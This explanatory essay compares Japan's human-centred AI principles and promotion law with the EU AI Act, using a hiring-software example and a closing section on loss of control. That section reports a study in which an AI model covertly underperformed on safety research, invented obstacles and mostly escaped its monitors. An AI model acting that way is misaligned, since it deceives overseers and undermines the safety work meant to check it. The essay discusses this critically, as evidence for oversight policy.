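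The May 2025 workshop, the centre's first large event, drew more than 170 people from 41 countries, 44% of them from government agencies. The governance group proposed a detailed map of existing frameworks, comparing what organisations are expected to do under each, with exercises to test whether people could use it. This would make it easier to follow different rules together without making them identical, and it is probably the most practical answer to the problem Harayama had described in February. Another group proposed a consortium to build data and tests for neglected languages and cultures. Students from Latin America and the United States had raised a similar problem at a 2024 meeting with the Japanese team, after interviewing gig workers who found tools such as ChatGPT hard to use because of cultural and linguistic bias.

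The language project made more visible progress. When GPAI's members met in November 2025, work on multilingual and multicultural AI was among the projects planned for 2026, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). The report does not mention the map of frameworks.

It does mention a project on agentic AI, a subject Harayama had discussed in March 2025 at the launch of the latest student survey. She distinguished AI agents, which act on a person's command, from agentic AI, which comes close to full autonomy, and asked whether a machine can have agency as humans do. She said people need to consider how far they can keep control before discussing the consequences, and she called this an urgent question.

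She returned to the subject in January 2026 at a forum in Hiroshima, where she spoke for all three centres under the title "AI for people and progress". The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026) says she presented projects on AI safety and agentic AI, workshops where experts develop new projects, and the student communities. Her centre's part in the agentic AI project is to collect examples of practical use. These could help answer her question about control if they record when a person can step in and whether anyone does.

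## How does her framing differ from approaches that start from risk?

Harayama starts with the society people want and then looks for technology that would help build it. Many others in AI policy start with what could go wrong. Some are legislators, who sort uses of AI by potential harm and impose stricter duties on the more dangerous ones, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Others worry about catastrophe, above all that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. Her approach has a lot in common with the EU's but has much less to offer on loss of control.

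### Too many rules or too few

Her clearest comment on regulation comes from her February 2025 dialogue with Habuka. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, she said that "excessive regulation could hinder technological development" but that disorderly progress increases the risks to society, so governments need to design their policies well.

Few people would disagree with her remark. She did not name a rule that she considers excessive or explain how to recognise one, so the remark is compatible with anything from a voluntary code to a strict law. It does imply that policymakers have to trade safety against progress. Three days later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected that idea at an event in Paris, where Harayama moderated a roundtable on AI safety institutions. He wanted clear red lines for how AI systems may behave, with regulation before any harm occurs, and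 argued that innovation cannot exist without safety, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GRASP/SAFE Mapping Launch Event* (2025). His argument works best for products that customers refuse to use until they trust them, and less well when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, an employer may be happy with hiring software that treats applicants unfairly, and then only a rule will protect the applicants.

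The EU's experience gives Harayama's worry some support. When EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they conceded that compliance had been a heavier burden than they expected. They blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. This shows that companies had to prepare for duties before anyone had told them how to meet them, but it is weaker evidence that the duties themselves hold technology back.

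### Similar aims, different duties

The EU's AI Act is also meant to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Cabinet Office's Social Principles also address risk. Under them, society must promote the proper assessment of risks and research to reduce them. The Social Principles also call for technical and other safeguards where AI increases the danger of harm from personal data.

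Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a system's legal category, whereas the Social Principles apply to any highly complex information system, however harmless. EU lawmakers banned a few practices outright and set strict requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, credit and policing. Some other systems must only be disclosed as AI, and most uses carry few duties or none.

Risk categories help a company see which rules apply to it, but they also give it a reason to argue about where each category begins and ends. In July 2026, lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which can make a product high-risk, to exclude software meant only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance. They also banned the sale of systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and of systems that foreseeably produce such images if the maker has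 not taken adequate precautions. That month, Japan's government noted similar public concern about people's likenesses and voices, and promised guidelines and legal analysis.

The AI Act also divides duties between the "provider", who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer", who uses it at work. The Japanese drafters gave responsibility to the "appropriate stakeholders", without specifying who they are. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the AI Act or take its product off the market, while the Social Principles carry no penalty.

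### Screening job applicants

Suppose a company buys software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The maker trained it on past hiring decisions, in which managers mostly chose men, so it marks women down without anyone at the company knowing.

Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, based on a Nikkei report about the draft principles, mentions Japanese officials' fear that AI could use gender or ethnicity in hiring without the employer's knowledge. The draft was to make companies responsible for explaining such decisions.

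The final Social Principles cover much of what a rejected woman would want. They rule out unjustified discrimination by gender and call for giving her a suitable explanation, including whether the company used AI, how it obtained the data and what it did to make sure the results were appropriate. Under the Principles, managers should also understand how bias gets into data, and people must decide for themselves how to use the ranking.

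But she cannot demand any of this under the Social Principles. The council did not set a limit on the gap between men's and women's scores, or say who should test for one. Japan's ordinary laws on equal employment and personal data still apply, but she would have to suspect the software before she could use them.

The AI Act is more specific and classes tools for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. The maker has to manage risks throughout the product's life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. Before selling it, the maker must also assess whether it meets the requirements, normally without an outside assessor. The employer has to appoint competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and tell applicants about its use. Breaking these rules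 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Almost none of these duties apply yet. The July amendment moved the date for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the duties of both maker and employer. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and, since August 2026, most of the transparency rules, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

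| Part of the AI Act | Effect on hiring software | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Employers may not use it to infer applicants' emotions, for example from a video interview | In force |
| AI literacy | Maker and employer must support their staff in learning about AI | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Bias checks | Maker and employer may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary | In force |
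| Transparency | The maker of an interviewing chatbot must ensure that applicants know it is AI | In force |
| High-risk duties | Risk management, data checks, human oversight and notice to applicants | From 2 December 2027 |

In December 2026, the AI Act does little more for the rejected woman than the Social Principles do. The software in this example only ranks written applications, so the rules on emotions and chatbots do not help her. The employer may check the tool for ethnic bias, but the duty to look for bias in high-risk systems has not started. The EU's separate data-protection law gives her some protection by restricting decisions made entirely by machine. From December 2027, the AI Act should do much more for her than the Social Principles, unless lawmakers postpone the high-risk duties again.

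### Where Japan's 2025 law stands

Nikkei expected the Social Principles to become a basis for legislation. Japan's AI law is quite different from the EU's. Most of the Japanese law took effect on 4 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. Its purpose clause, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), describes AI as a fundamental technology for developing Japan's economy and society. The law provides for a national AI plan and a headquarters led by the prime minister. The government can study harmful cases and give companies guidance, but the law sets no fines for companies that ignore the guidance.

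Guidelines followed on 19 December 2025. The government says that they and the law encourage companies and citizens to take voluntary steps. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), adopted that July, still cites the Social Principles, and its first principle is to achieve them by promoting innovation while reducing risks. The government also wants Japan to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

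The plan says more about risk than that slogan suggests. Officials list chains of malfunctions, cyberattacks by AI acting on its own, job losses and uncertainty about who is responsible. They promise to keep the AI law under review, expand advice services for people harmed by AI and get companies to set up complaint procedures. The rejected applicant might therefore get advice and someone to complain to, but would still have no right under the AI law to have the tool tested.

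Current law still does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible when an AI agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Harayama's board had raised much the same problem in 2017. On 24 November 2026, a government panel of 12 experts began discussing who should pay in such cases. It aims to report as early as June 2027.

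Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed the strategy in the journal *Risk Sciences*. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, from October 2026, summarises their findings. They think voluntary guidelines can work in Japan because companies are used to following informal advice from ministries and care about their reputations. Since the law passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply and trial use in companies has approached international levels, but the timing alone does not show that the law caused these changes.

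They found two main limits. Small and medium-sized firms still lag behind large ones in using AI, because making AI cheaper to try does not give them the money, technical staff or managerial authority to reorganise. Voluntary compliance also offers weak protection against rare events with severe consequences. They also warn that a law designed to promote AI may make it harder to introduce regulation later, although regular revision of the plan leaves some room to adjust.

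### What a list of dangers leaves out

Wang and Yokoyama also give a good argument for Harayama's starting point. They see the economic and social harm from not using AI as Japan's urgent problem. The country is short of workers in nursing, farming, construction and transport, and a law that only restricts dangerous systems doesn't help a nursing home that has too few staff and no suitable tools.

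Rules based on risk can also miss problems of access. The 2017 board worried about older people who could not book a shared taxi without a smartphone. A booking app would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so its maker could obey the Act and still exclude them. Classifying a tool by risk also doesn't establish whether it is worth having. Hiring software could pass every bias test while filtering out people with unusual careers whom a local employer badly needs. Someone who starts with the tool's purpose is more likely to ask whether the employer needed software to rank applicants at all.

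The Japanese text is also broader on education, because it covers the whole population. The AI Act's main educational duty concerns people who work with AI. EU lawmakers softened that duty in July 2026, partly because a strict version was hard on smaller firms, but they still wanted governments to offer training and resources.

Japan may, however, lack trust more than education. In surveys by Yokoyama's team, Japanese respondents were among the best at objective questions about AI but had the least confidence in their own understanding. The researchers found that reluctance to use AI came mainly from a lack of trust. If so, enforceable protection might encourage people to use AI, although the surveys do not test this. Such an effect would weaken the argument that regulation and adoption conflict.

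### Could people lose control?

According to slides from the Cabinet Office, the task of Harayama's 2017 board was to examine technology that already existed or would arrive soon, and to balance the benefits against the risks. The board therefore had little reason to dwell on catastrophe, but the Japanese report, published by CSTI, includes a separate column titled "Will artificial intelligence surpass humans?"

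In the column, the board said it was almost impossible for AI to set its own objectives. It considered human extinction by AI unlikely for decades, but called for a balance between dealing with present problems and preparing for the worst cases. Elsewhere in the report, it listed controllability as a research topic. These were the views of a board she chaired in 2017 and may not reflect her personal opinion today.

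The claim about objectives was easier to defend at the time. AlphaGo, for instance, played a game whose goal its makers had set. In the 2026 plan, the Japanese government describes agentic AI that repeatedly plans, acts, checks the results and revises its plans. People still choose the overall task, but the system chooses many of the steps, and a badly chosen step can do harm.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical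 doubts, and OpenAI thought that it would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

This shows that a model can depart from the task people gave it and hide that it did so, which makes "almost impossible" look too confident. It does not show that a model invented a long-term goal of its own, and it provides very little evidence about extinction. The board's forecast about extinction covered decades, so nine years is too short to settle it. Its advice to prepare for worst cases as well as present problems now looks better supported than its reason for thinking the worst cases remote.

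Harayama does not appear to have said publicly whether she still agrees with the column. At the Paris event in February 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that autonomous systems might set goals that conflict with human well-being, in the worst case with "self-destructive outcomes". Her centre's account of the event does not include a response from her. She came closest to the subject a month later, when she asked about control of agentic AI. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's description of her January 2026 talk in Hiroshima does not mention catastrophe.

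Others in Japan have been more direct about loss of control. Prime Minister Takaichi called it a new security challenge in November 2026, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Two months earlier, Hirano, who had served on the Social Principles council, discussed it in Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 2] Addressing the Challenge of AI Uncontrollability* (2026).

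People who start from catastrophic risk want to know in advance which systems need testing, what the tests should measure and which results should stop a developer. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers part of this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Computing is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model may be more harmful, but a developer can tell before release whether these duties apply.

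The Social Principles contain no such threshold, required test or condition for stopping. Japan's 2026 plan partly fills this gap by giving the AI Safety Institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models and passing the results to ministries, but its governance measures do not specify any result that would prevent a release. The government also lists possible roles for people, from direct involvement in each task to general monitoring, but says these are still under discussion.

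This is a problem for human-centred policy by its own standards. Under the Social Principles, people decide how to use AI, but their decisions only matter if the system follows them. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect when it did not, and an ordinary employer or hospital would have even less chance. Someone has to run the tests first and have the authority to act on a bad result.
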